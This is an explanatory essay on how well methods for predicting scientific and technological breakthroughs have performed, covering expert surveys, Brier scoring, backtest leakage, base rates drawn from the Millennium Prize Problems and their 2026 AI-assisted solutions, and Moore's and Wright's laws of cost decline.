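# The track record of methods for predicting scientific and technological breakthroughs

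## What is being forecast, by whom, and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will discover or invent, when, and how well it will work. The definition in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) covers "the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of a useful machine, material or process. The practice became an organised discipline in the United States after the Second World War. In 1945 a committee under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán surveyed future military technology for the Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to assist the Air Force, later developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. Forecasters now also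 extrapolate trends, run prediction markets, analyse scientific papers by computer and question AI models.

Funders and governments care most about breakthroughs, which are results or inventions that change what a field can do or study. They have to spend money or prepare for a threat years before anyone knows whether a breakthrough will come.

In a current case, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to determine whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of atoms, light or electrical circuits, and DARPA calls one useful if its computations are worth more than it costs. The agency's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative pays companies in stages. A company can receive up to $1 million to describe a plausible machine, up to $15 million to write a research plan that names the risks and the prototypes needed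 to reduce them, and up to $300 million to work with government teams who check whether the company could build the machine as designed. In October 2026, two companies were in the first stage, seven in the second and six in the third. Full awards to those six would total $1.8 billion. DARPA has to decide on incomplete evidence which companies should advance to the next, much larger award.

*Making Our Own Luck*, which draws on Willis's experience as an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, describes two mistakes a funder can make. The first is concentrating money on a goal before the science is ready, which leads to expensive disappointment. Willis's examples are the 1971 War on Cancer, which assumed a cure within a decade, the drive for a commercial fusion plant by the mid-1990s, and the national Alzheimer's plan that promised effective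 treatment by 2025. The second is spreading money evenly, which may underfund the most promising work. A good forecast would help a funder decide how much to concentrate its money and how much to spread it.

### Four questions in one

DARPA's programme contains four questions that people often run together.

Some forecasts try to identify which field will produce a breakthrough. In quantum computing, the "fields" are rival kinds of hardware, such as trapped ions, neutral atoms, photons, silicon spins and superconducting circuits. Analysts make these forecasts by looking for bursts of publications and citations, by asking panels of experts to name promising topics, and by horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter to a government, funder or profession.

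Some forecasts concern whether a particular project will succeed. DARPA must judge IonQ's plan and IBM's separately, just as a medical funder must judge each grant application. Review panels make most of these judgments. Other forecasters start from the base rate, which is how often comparable past projects succeeded, or get a probability from a prediction market or an AI model.

Forecasts of when someone will reach a named milestone usually come from Delphi and other expert surveys, prediction markets, or forecasting tournaments. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Forecasting tournaments score many people on the same questions. In a typical example, the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance of a quantum computer able to break today's encryption at 28–49%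 within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

Some forecasts predict how much a measured quantity will change. Engineers can track the cost of a calculation or the error rate of a processor year by year and extend the trend, as the computer industry did with Moore's law. The forecaster then scores the size of the error rather than marking the forecast right or wrong. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was about 3% too high.

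An answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others. DARPA estimates that at least one company will more likely than not build a useful machine by 2033, reasoning that the technical obstacles differ from company to company. If the obstacles were fully independent and only the six companies in the final stage counted, each would need only an 11% chance for the group to reach 50%, since the probability of all six failing would be 0.89 to the sixth power, or about 0.5. A funder could therefore be right to back the group while expecting any particular company to fail. If the companies share an obstacle, the group's chance falls towards that of a single company, however many companies enter.

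DARPA's "more likely than not" by 2033 is compatible with the survey's lower 28–49% by about 2035 because the forecasts are for different milestones. A machine could earn back its cost, DARPA's milestone, by solving problems in chemistry, for example, long before it could break a code, which is the survey's milestone.

### Who commissions forecasts, and for what

Intelligence agencies want early warning of new technical capabilities. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wrote in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* that spotting them took too much time and too many experts, who did little systematic checking of their work against events. From 2011 to 2017, the FUSE programme paid several teams to use computers to find areas of exceptional growth in the scientific literature. Murdick and Klavans report in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (2026)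 that none of the teams fully met the programme's accuracy requirements in that time. Later work did meet them in most fields, but Klavans co-authored it and so is not a neutral judge of it. IARPA also paid for forecasts of dated milestones through a programme called ForeST and its public tournament, SciCast.

Research funders want to know where to put money. NIH's portfolio analysis office runs an algorithm over more than 35 million publications and displays topics that, according to NIH's *What is a predicted breakthrough and what is the video showing*, are likely to yield a transformative result within two to twelve years. NSF, the US government's general science funder, has committed up to $51.4 million over five years to teams that model how particular technologies' capabilities, production and use will develop, and which investments would change that.

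National foresight programmes serve a wider range of users. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971. According to Kurogi's (2025) overview of the twelfth round, *第12回科学技術予測調査*, the results feed into the government's basic plan for science and technology, and funders, think tanks and companies may also use them. NISTEP's 2024 invitation lists about 836 topics in eight fields. Respondents judge how important each topic is, how Japan compares with other countries, and when in the period to 2055 it will become reality.

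Most decisions about research funding still don't use formal forecasting methods. Murdick and Klavans cite a 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, of 79 programme managers at seven federal agencies. The managers found new research directions mainly through conferences, reading, workshops and their networks of colleagues. Formal methods have to improve on this informal judgement, but nobody records how well it does.

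The National Research Council committee held that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, whether or not its content was right. That is a sensible goal, but it is much harder to use as a test than accuracy, which outsiders can at least check. Nobody sees the decisions that people would have made without the forecast, and the sponsor of a failed forecast can always say that it stimulated useful discussion.

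### What counts as a breakthrough

To check a forecast of a breakthrough, researchers have to choose a marker, an observable event that stands for the breakthrough. They have used major prizes, heavy citation, drug approval and the solution of a known problem. Each marker gives a different list of breakthroughs, so the same forecast can be right by one marker and wrong by another.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identified the gene for the hormone leptin in 1994, which changed how scientists understood obesity and drew many other laboratories into the subject. A 1996 forecast that leptin would be a breakthrough would have looked right within a few years if scored by citations. If scored by prizes, it would have looked wrong until 2010, when Friedman and Douglas Coleman won a Lasker Award. Standard questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV are a harder case. Willis and colleagues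 count them as a breakthrough because they gave patients and activists evidence that relieving symptoms mattered even without a cure, but could find no significant recognition for the people who developed them. Prize committees give less attention to clinical practice and social science, so scoring by prizes underrates people who forecast well in those areas.

The measures disagree in the opposite direction on the painkiller Vioxx. It had a surge of papers, acclaim and approval from the US drug regulator, so a forecaster who picked it was correct by citations or by approval. Willis treats it as a false positive because, five years after approval, researchers linked it to serious heart and circulatory problems and the manufacturer withdrew it.

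Citations are useful because every field produces them in large numbers. Murdick and Klavans, who use them, note that authors cite some papers out of ceremony or to criticise them, that citation habits differ between fields, and that groups of researchers can inflate one another's counts. A solved problem is usually the clearest marker of a breakthrough, because specialists can agree on whether a proof or a measurement settles the matter. But lists of open problems leave out discoveries that nobody is looking for. For example, doctors already believed that stress caused stomach ulcers when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes them.

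How hard breakthroughs are to predict also depends on the marker used to define them. Murdick and Klavans sort science into roughly 100,000 small research communities and single out the top 10,000 by predicted citations, so a random pick lands in that group one time in ten. Very few topics lead to a Nobel or Lasker prize, so a random pick would almost never be one of them. If 30% of a method's picks were breakthroughs, that would be a modest result by the first marker and a very impressive one by the second.

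### Scoring a set of forecasts

Once the marker is fixed, each forecast becomes a yes-or-no question, and the forecaster gives a probability that the answer is yes. The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. A perfect record scores 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

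The table shows an invented example with five milestones due in the same year. Each cell gives the probability, followed by the squared error.

| Milestone | Happened? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Flat baseline | Baseline by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approves a drug that has finished its last trial | Yes | 90% (0.01) | 40% (0.36) | 20% (0.64) | 60% (0.16) |
| Fusion experiment reaches its target energy | No | 10% (0.01) | 20% (0.04) | 20% (0.04) | 10% (0.01) |
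| Quantum processor meets a stated error rate | No | 20% (0.04) | 20% (0.04) | 20% (0.04) | 10% (0.01) |
| New telescope opens on schedule | No | 70% (0.49) | 30% (0.09) | 20% (0.04) | 30% (0.09) |
| Two laboratories confirm a room-temperature superconductor | No | 10% (0.01) | 10% (0.01) | 20% (0.04) | 5% (0.0025) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.112** | **0.108** | **0.160** | **0.055** |

A and B end with almost the same score. A did much better on the drug but lost that advantage on the telescope, because squaring the error penalizes a confident mistake heavily.

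Judging whether A or B has any skill requires a baseline, a simple rule that takes no insight to apply. Suppose that one in five past milestones was met on time. The flat baseline then gives every milestone a 20% chance and scores 0.160. Forecasters often report skill as the share of the baseline's error that they removed, which is 1 − 0.112/0.160, or 30%, for A and about 33% for B. A slightly better baseline, shown in the last column, uses a separate past success rate for each type of milestone and beats both A and B by a wide margin.

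Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Five questions are far too few to test this. A said 10% twice and neither event occurred, which is consistent with a true rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. Calibration is also not enough by itself. The flat baseline is perfectly calibrated here, since it gave 20% to all five events and one happened, but it gave the drug and the superconductor the same probability. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) makes the same point with someone who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin. A useful forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, which researchers call discrimination or resolution.

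The Brier score is popular because it gives forecasters no reason to shade their answers. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't affect the second term on the right. The first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so the best strategy is to state one's real belief. The formula also shows that the score barely penalizes large relative errors about unlikely events, which matters a good deal for breakthroughs. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5% and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is too low by a factor of five, and a funder might care very much about the difference. But the error adds only 0.04 squared, or 0.0016, to an unavoidable expected penalty of 0.0475, and chance variation in scores will hide it over any realistic number of questions.

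### Faults to look for in a claimed record

Muehlhauser wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how much it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He looked for past exercises he could learn from and found almost none. Most of the faults he encountered also appear in claims about short-range forecasts.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 a group of forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 and "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. Whether they were right depends on what "reliable" and "general" mean, which the forecaster or a friend often decides. The futurist Ray Kurzweil graded 108 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he found 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a success rate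 of 94%. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers rated 172 predictions from the same book, judging 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers found only 30% true. Kurzweil and the volunteers split the same text into different numbers of predictions, which explains part of the gap, but the gap is still far too large to take a self-assessment on trust. Open Philanthropy acknowledges a milder form of the problem, since the person who made a prediction about a grant usually also scores it.

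Even precise forecasts can become impossible to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans who would be aged 14 and over in 2000, but a study that Open Philanthropy commissioned found two sources that disagreed on the actual number, one of which counted from age 15. Old forecasts also seldom come with probabilities, which makes them hard to score. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90%.

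Selective memory is harder to spot, because each remembered case may be true. Muehlhauser observes that writers list predictions that now look prescient or ones that look embarrassing, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. Stories about overlooked geniuses are selective in the same way, including Katalin Karikó's, which people often cite as proof that review panels cannot recognise a breakthrough. She struggled for years to win grants for the mRNA work that later earned her a Nobel Prize, but judging the panels also requires knowing how many other applicants they rejected, and how many of those rejections were right. The remedy is to compile a complete list of forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

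A backtest is a trial of a method on past data, using only what people knew at the time. It saves years of waiting but is prone to leakage, in which knowledge of the outcome slips into the test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Enron restated its earnings for 1998–2001 in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a trading rule tested on them today uses numbers that no investor had at the time. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses only questions whose answers are known. A question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could be included only because the answer is no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published benchmark, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. Search engines can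 also cause leakage. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gives prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world news only with the pandemic.

Even partial leakage of an outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as moving a forecast part of the way from the value it would have had without the leak towards the outcome. If that value was 30% and the event happened, the squared error would be 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.1225.

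The usual check for leakage, meaning that an AI model has seen the answers in training, is to compare its scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can suggest leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that came due after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by enough that the usual check would have flagged them. Models have fresher knowledge of the period just after their cutoff than of later months, and that alone produces the pattern. Two better tests are to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or to compare the model with another whose training data cannot contain the answers. On commercial models, these tests found one clear sign of leakage, and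 no significant leakage in five other models that the usual check would have flagged.

An ordinary method can look good if the baseline is too easy to beat, as the two baseline columns in the table show. For example, anyone in 2019 could have correctly predicted that the world would have more than 5 billion people ten years later. In his studies of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock guarded against this by giving every question a fixed set of possible answers, so that he knew how often random guessing would succeed. Long-range technology forecasts can rarely be set up this way, but a survey of educated laypeople or a straight-line extension of the past trend would usually work as a baseline. Many test questions used to compare models with human forecasters come from public prediction sites, and a model with access to the crowd's estimates there can match human performance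 by copying them.

Scores are also unreliable when few questions have come due. If the telescope in the table had opened on time, A would have scored 0.032 and B 0.188 instead of nearly tying. The problem is much worse for rare events. If each of five breakthroughs has a 10% chance, there is a 59% chance that none of them happens, and the record then cannot separate a forecaster who said 10% from one who said 1%. It takes 29 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about 300 if the true chance is 1%. Long horizons leave even fewer questions to score. Tetlock asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

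A large number of questions can also mislead when many of them depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who is asked about American politics in 2025 and thinks either side is equally likely to win the presidential election. Suppose there are 20 questions and the election decides the answer to each. An honest forecast of 50% on every question guarantees a score of 0.25. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers every question with full confidence is equally likely to score 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. That average is twice as bad, but half the time this forecaster gets all 20 questions right and ranks first.

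## Starting from how often breakthroughs have happened

In the invented table of milestones, the rule that beat both forecasters used only the past success rate for each type of milestone. Many forecasters start with such a base rate because it requires no theory of how the breakthrough will happen. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one. They divide the number of successes by the total time people waited for them, and convert that rate into a probability for the forecast period. Then they adjust the probability for how the present case differs.

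The seven Millennium Prize Problems show how the procedure works and how it can fail. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed these unsolved problems in May 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. The list is fixed, and a panel of experts recorded probabilities in 2025, about a year before AI systems solved two of the problems.

### From a count to a probability

Between May 2000, when the list of seven Millennium Prize Problems came out, and the middle of 2025, mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. The other six each stayed open for the whole period, about 25 years, and Poincaré adds about three more years. That makes one solution in roughly 154 problem-years, a rate of 0.0065 per problem per year.

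To turn a yearly rate r into a probability over t years, cut the period into n short slices, each with a chance of rt/n. The chance that nothing happens in any slice is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rt) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−r × t).

From mid-2025 to the end of 2030 is 5.5 years, so each problem had a 3.5% chance of being solved. The chance of all six staying open was 0.965^6, or 0.81, which leaves a 19% chance of at least one being solved. The same calculation gives 9% by the end of 2027 and 45% by the end of 2040.

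One success is very little to go on. A standard 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the true rate could be between 0.00016 and 0.036, and the chance by 2030 between 0.5% and 70%. In 2001 the count was zero, which taken literally would have meant that nobody would ever solve one of the problems. The usual fix is to add one imaginary success, which gives a rate of one divided by the waiting time so far.

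### Choosing the reference class

A larger class gives a steadier rate but includes cases that resemble the target less. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) asked whether history could predict how long a Clay problem such as P versus NP would wait for a proof. They could not reject the simplest model, a constant rate of 0.01 proofs per conjecture per year, which implies an average wait of 100 years.

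*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts, 2020) collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and resolved. It used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which finds the share of open conjectures that stayed unresolved at each age and multiplies these shares together. A conjecture that is still open therefore counts for every year it has lasted, without any guess about when it will be resolved. The result fits a half-life of about 100 years, or a resolution rate of 0.69% a year. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the figure. One likely bias is that conjectures settled within two years seldom become famous enough for a Wikipedia page, which makes waits look longer than they are.

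Mathematicians also keep lists of less famous problems. One is Ben Green's 100 open problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025 among the list's 101 entries, or about 2% per problem per year.

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster (someone with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), counts the Millennium problems differently in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He objects to "one in 25 years" because the problems are much older than the list. They had been around for about 100 years on average, and only one had been solved, which taken literally is one success in 700 problem-years. But Clay chose problems that were still open in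 2000, so none could have been solved before then, and including those earlier years makes the rate artificially low.

The table applies each rate to the six problems that were open in mid-2025.

| Reference class | Yearly rate per problem | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium problems, counted from when each arose | 0.0014 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Millennium problems since 2000 | 0.0065 | 9% | 19% | 45% |
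| Wikipedia conjectures (AI Impacts) | 0.0069 | 10% | 20% | 48% |
| Conjectures studied by Hisano and Sornette | 0.01 | 14% | 28% | 61% |
| Green's list, 2019–2025 (METR) | 0.02 | 26% | 48% | 84% |

The 2030 figure ranges from 5% to 48% depending on the reference class, and no formula determines which class is right. Green's problems are probably easier than Clay's, so the last row is best treated as an upper limit. The first row has the selection problem. The three middle rows agree fairly well, and a careful forecaster in 2025 could have defended any figure from 9% to 14% for 2027.

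### What forecasters said in 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry specialists, economists and policy experts, and 60 superforecasters. The median answers were about 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, experts gave 20.4% and superforecasters 20.5%.

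The first two figures almost match the Millennium base rate, but they describe a narrower event. A yes would require five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. Clay would also have to recognise the solution, and its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A yes by the end of 2027 therefore required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025, only months after the panel answered. At the historical rate, the chance of any solution in half a year, with or without AI, was about 2%, a fifth of the panel's 10%. Some members may have expected AI to speed up mathematics immediately, but it seems likelier that many had not read the rules.

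Mayland had read them, and gave 2% for 2027. He also noted that Clay took seven years to recognise Perelman's proof. For later dates he went far above the base rate, to 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and Mayland had to judge whether this was hype. He was unsure how much he could learn from scores on mathematical benchmarks, since the prize problems demand deep thought over long periods. Before settling on a number, he imagined that he had been wrong and asked why. He concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

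### Two solutions in ten weeks

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that solutions to the equations describing fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where they stop being smooth, in finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI started the system on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of them had been solved. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once, and the effort took about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher.

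On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had compiled the code dozens of times, confirmed with two separate tools that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and run the proof through several independently written checkers.

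Both results came well within the period for which the base rate had given a probability of about 9%. The answer to the LEAP question for 2027, however, will almost certainly be no, because the two-year wait under Clay's rules runs from September 2026 to September 2028. An expert who said 10% will then get a Brier score of 0.01, and Mayland, at 2%, will get 0.0004. Both scores will be excellent, even though the development the question was meant to anticipate arrived more than a year before the deadline.

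The answer for 2030 depends on Clay. If it takes as long as it did over Poincaré, recognition will come in 2033. The Riemann proof must also be published in a qualifying outlet, which is an obstacle because Alpöge released only code and, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Math*, on the news site AIAIAI.FYI, reports that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that a decision on the award is pending. Torres cites an account in which an expert guided Claude for months, but this matters less here because the question covers substantial AI assistance as well as unaided proof.

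### What one miss proves

Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Someone did, so the squared error is 0.81. That is a poor score, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes get one like it. If they give 10% to each of ten unrelated events, there is a 65% chance that at least one happens.

One outcome should shift an observer's confidence by a limited amount. Suppose a rival forecaster had put the chance of a solution at 60% rather than 10%. The solution was six times as probable under the rival's forecast. An observer who first thought the 10% forecast nine times as plausible as the rival's should now think it one and a half times as plausible, or 60 to 40.

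The second solution is much harder to reconcile with the old rate, which implied about a 0.1% chance that two of six problems would be solved between mid-2025 and late November 2026. That figure assumes that the solutions were independent, which they weren't, because rapidly improving AI models were behind both. But this shared cause is also the problem with the old rate, since a constant rate doesn't account for a new tool that changes the odds on every problem at once.

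### How much the rate changed

A better test uses many problems, and evidence of this kind grew quickly during 2026. In its August note, METR plotted when problems on several existing lists were solved and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. Fixed lists have an advantage over counts of papers because nobody can add easy problems to them later. Monthly combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but METR does not treat this as a measure of discovery.

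METR found that researchers had used AI to solve three problems on the lists in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The faster pace on Green's list, for example, could be due to chance. In the eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, people and AI systems settled two of its problems and half of a third. At the earlier pace of just under two a year, the expected number for that period is about 1.2, and three or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. METR judged the Hilbert and Millennium lists too sparse to show a trend. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, the recent pace was slower than before 2010.

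The collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is much larger and showed a clearer rise, but its dates are poor. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper that the website cites for it, against the advice of the site's maintainer, Thomas Bloom. The resulting series also jumps in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for the jump. AI agents gathered all of the note's data, and METR expects some errors to remain. The note also covers only public discoveries, so it would miss any that AI companies had kept private.

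The evidence was much clearer by December. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Fewer than 32 solutions in those 34 years implies a rate of at most about 1% a year, in line with Hisano and Sornette. At that rate, about 0.5 of the 100 problems would be expected to be resolved in six months, so the observed rate was roughly 70 times higher.

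The ranking is an imperfect measure of importance, because papers mention a problem often for many other reasons. AI companies also have an incentive to aim at famous problems, so the top 100 may have moved faster than mathematics as a whole. The surge itself prompted the analysis, which tends to select a striking window. None of these weaknesses could plausibly produce a gap of that size. AI also did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

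### Why the old rate failed

A base rate forecast assumes that the conditions under which people collected the cases will continue. The formula above assumes that each problem has the same chance of being solved every year, however old it is and whatever tools mathematicians have. Hisano and Sornette warned in 2012 that this assumption was doubtful. They thought the process was too changeable and the data too sparse for a meaningful forecast, because growth in the number of mathematicians hid the true distribution of waiting times.

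Neither wait was unusual in length. OpenAI puts the age of the Navier–Stokes question at about 90 years, and Riemann's hypothesis was 167 years old. With a half-life of 100 years, about 54% of conjectures would still be open after 90 years and 31% after 167. Past waits gave a reasonable picture of how long famous problems stay open when people work on them, but they could not be used to predict when AI would start working on them too.

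The yearly rate is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. For most of history, the number of attempts depended on how many qualified people cared about a problem. OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how far AI has loosened that limit. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372, or 9%. It counted 63% of those as full solutions, so about 6% of attempts solved the problem completely. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 by the paper's estimate. Three proofs had already been withdrawn when the paper was written. When attempts are this cheap, successes per attempt are a more useful base rate than successes per year.

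### The signs by late 2025

Some evidence that the rate might change was available when the LEAP panel answered, or soon after. In July 2025 AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats that summer as a turning point. Hassabis, whose remark had impressed Mayland, turned out to be nearly right about the date, though a competitor produced the proof.

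The number of Erdős problems marked "solved" is an unreliable measure of how often new proofs are found. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people noticed solutions that were already years old. Scientific American reports that, starting in October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 more within months. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. A forecaster who counted every status change would therefore have overestimated what AI could prove, though dismissing them all as literature search would have missed the original proofs.

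By the end of 2025, AI had not solved any problem on the Hilbert, Smale, Millennium or Green lists. In August 2026, a writer at Understanding AI noted that OpenAI's Astra model had tried and failed to solve the Millennium problems, and guessed that it had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it attempted. Counts of solved famous problems were the last indicator to change, so a forecaster who waited for them had almost no warning.

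The sensible response to signs like these is to mix two rates. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 gave a 25% chance that AI would soon make solutions ten times as frequent, and a 75% chance that nothing would change. The faster rate gives a 62% chance of a solution by the end of 2027 and 88% by 2030. Weighting the two cases gives 23% and 37%, compared with 9% and 19% from the old rate alone. The 2030 figure is close to Mayland's 40%. Even a modest suspicion that conditions are about to change can therefore more than double a short-range forecast, and most of the resulting probability comes from that suspicion rather than from the historical count.

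The same difficulty arises for the four Millennium problems still open in December 2026. The rate from 2000 to mid-2025 gives a 3% chance that at least one of them will be solved by the end of 2027. The rate since mid-2025, two solutions in about eight problem-years, gives about 64%. The first estimate is based on a period when AI could not do this work. The second is based on only two solutions, and it does not account for OpenAI's agents having tried all six problems in September without solving these four.

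## Extending a measured trend

When people measure a quantity every year, such as the price of a solar module, a forecaster can fit a curve to the past values and extend it. Many of these series cover decades, so researchers can also check how far off such forecasts would have been in the past. Rare events, such as the solution of a famous mathematical problem, provide almost no data for fitting a curve.

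### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, a growth rate of about 40% a year. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for the claim that a technology's cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × exp(μt).

Here μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, and it is negative when the cost is falling. For solar modules μ is about −0.10, so the cost halves roughly every seven years.

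Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It ties cost to experience, meaning the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^ω.

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^ω, so the cost falls when ω is negative. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate ω at −0.38 for solar modules. At that value, each doubling cuts the cost by 23%, since 2^−0.38 is 0.77.

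The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast whenever cumulative output grows at a steady rate. If the logarithm of cumulative output rises by r a year, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost changes by ω × r a year, where ω is the exponent in Wright's law. This is a constant yearly change, as in Moore's law. For solar modules r was 0.318, so Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost changed by −0.121 a year, which matches the time trend over the same years.

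Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the pace of production changes. If governments subsidised solar modules and production accelerated, Wright's law would imply that the cost falls faster, while Moore's law would imply that it keeps falling at the same rate. A funder considering such a subsidy needs to know whether making more units causes the cost to fall. The correlation between production and cost can't settle this alone, because cheaper products also sell in larger numbers.

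### How wrong a trend forecast is likely to be

A single line on a graph gives no idea of its own reliability. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They write y for the logarithm of cost and assume that each year

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + a random shock,

where the shocks average zero and have standard deviation s. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, and μ is the drift. A shock such as a shortage of raw materials moves the starting point for every later year. The older practice of drawing a straight line through the logarithms treats each shock as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

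They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in y. The intermediate values cancel, so this average is the total change in y over those m years, divided by m. The forecast for t years ahead is the latest y plus t times the estimated drift.

This forecast can miss because new shocks will arrive. Each adds s² to the variance, which makes s²t over t years. It can also miss because the estimated drift is wrong. An average of m noisy changes has variance s²/m, and an error in the drift repeats every year, so it contributes s²t²/m. Together,

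error variance = s²(t + t²/m).

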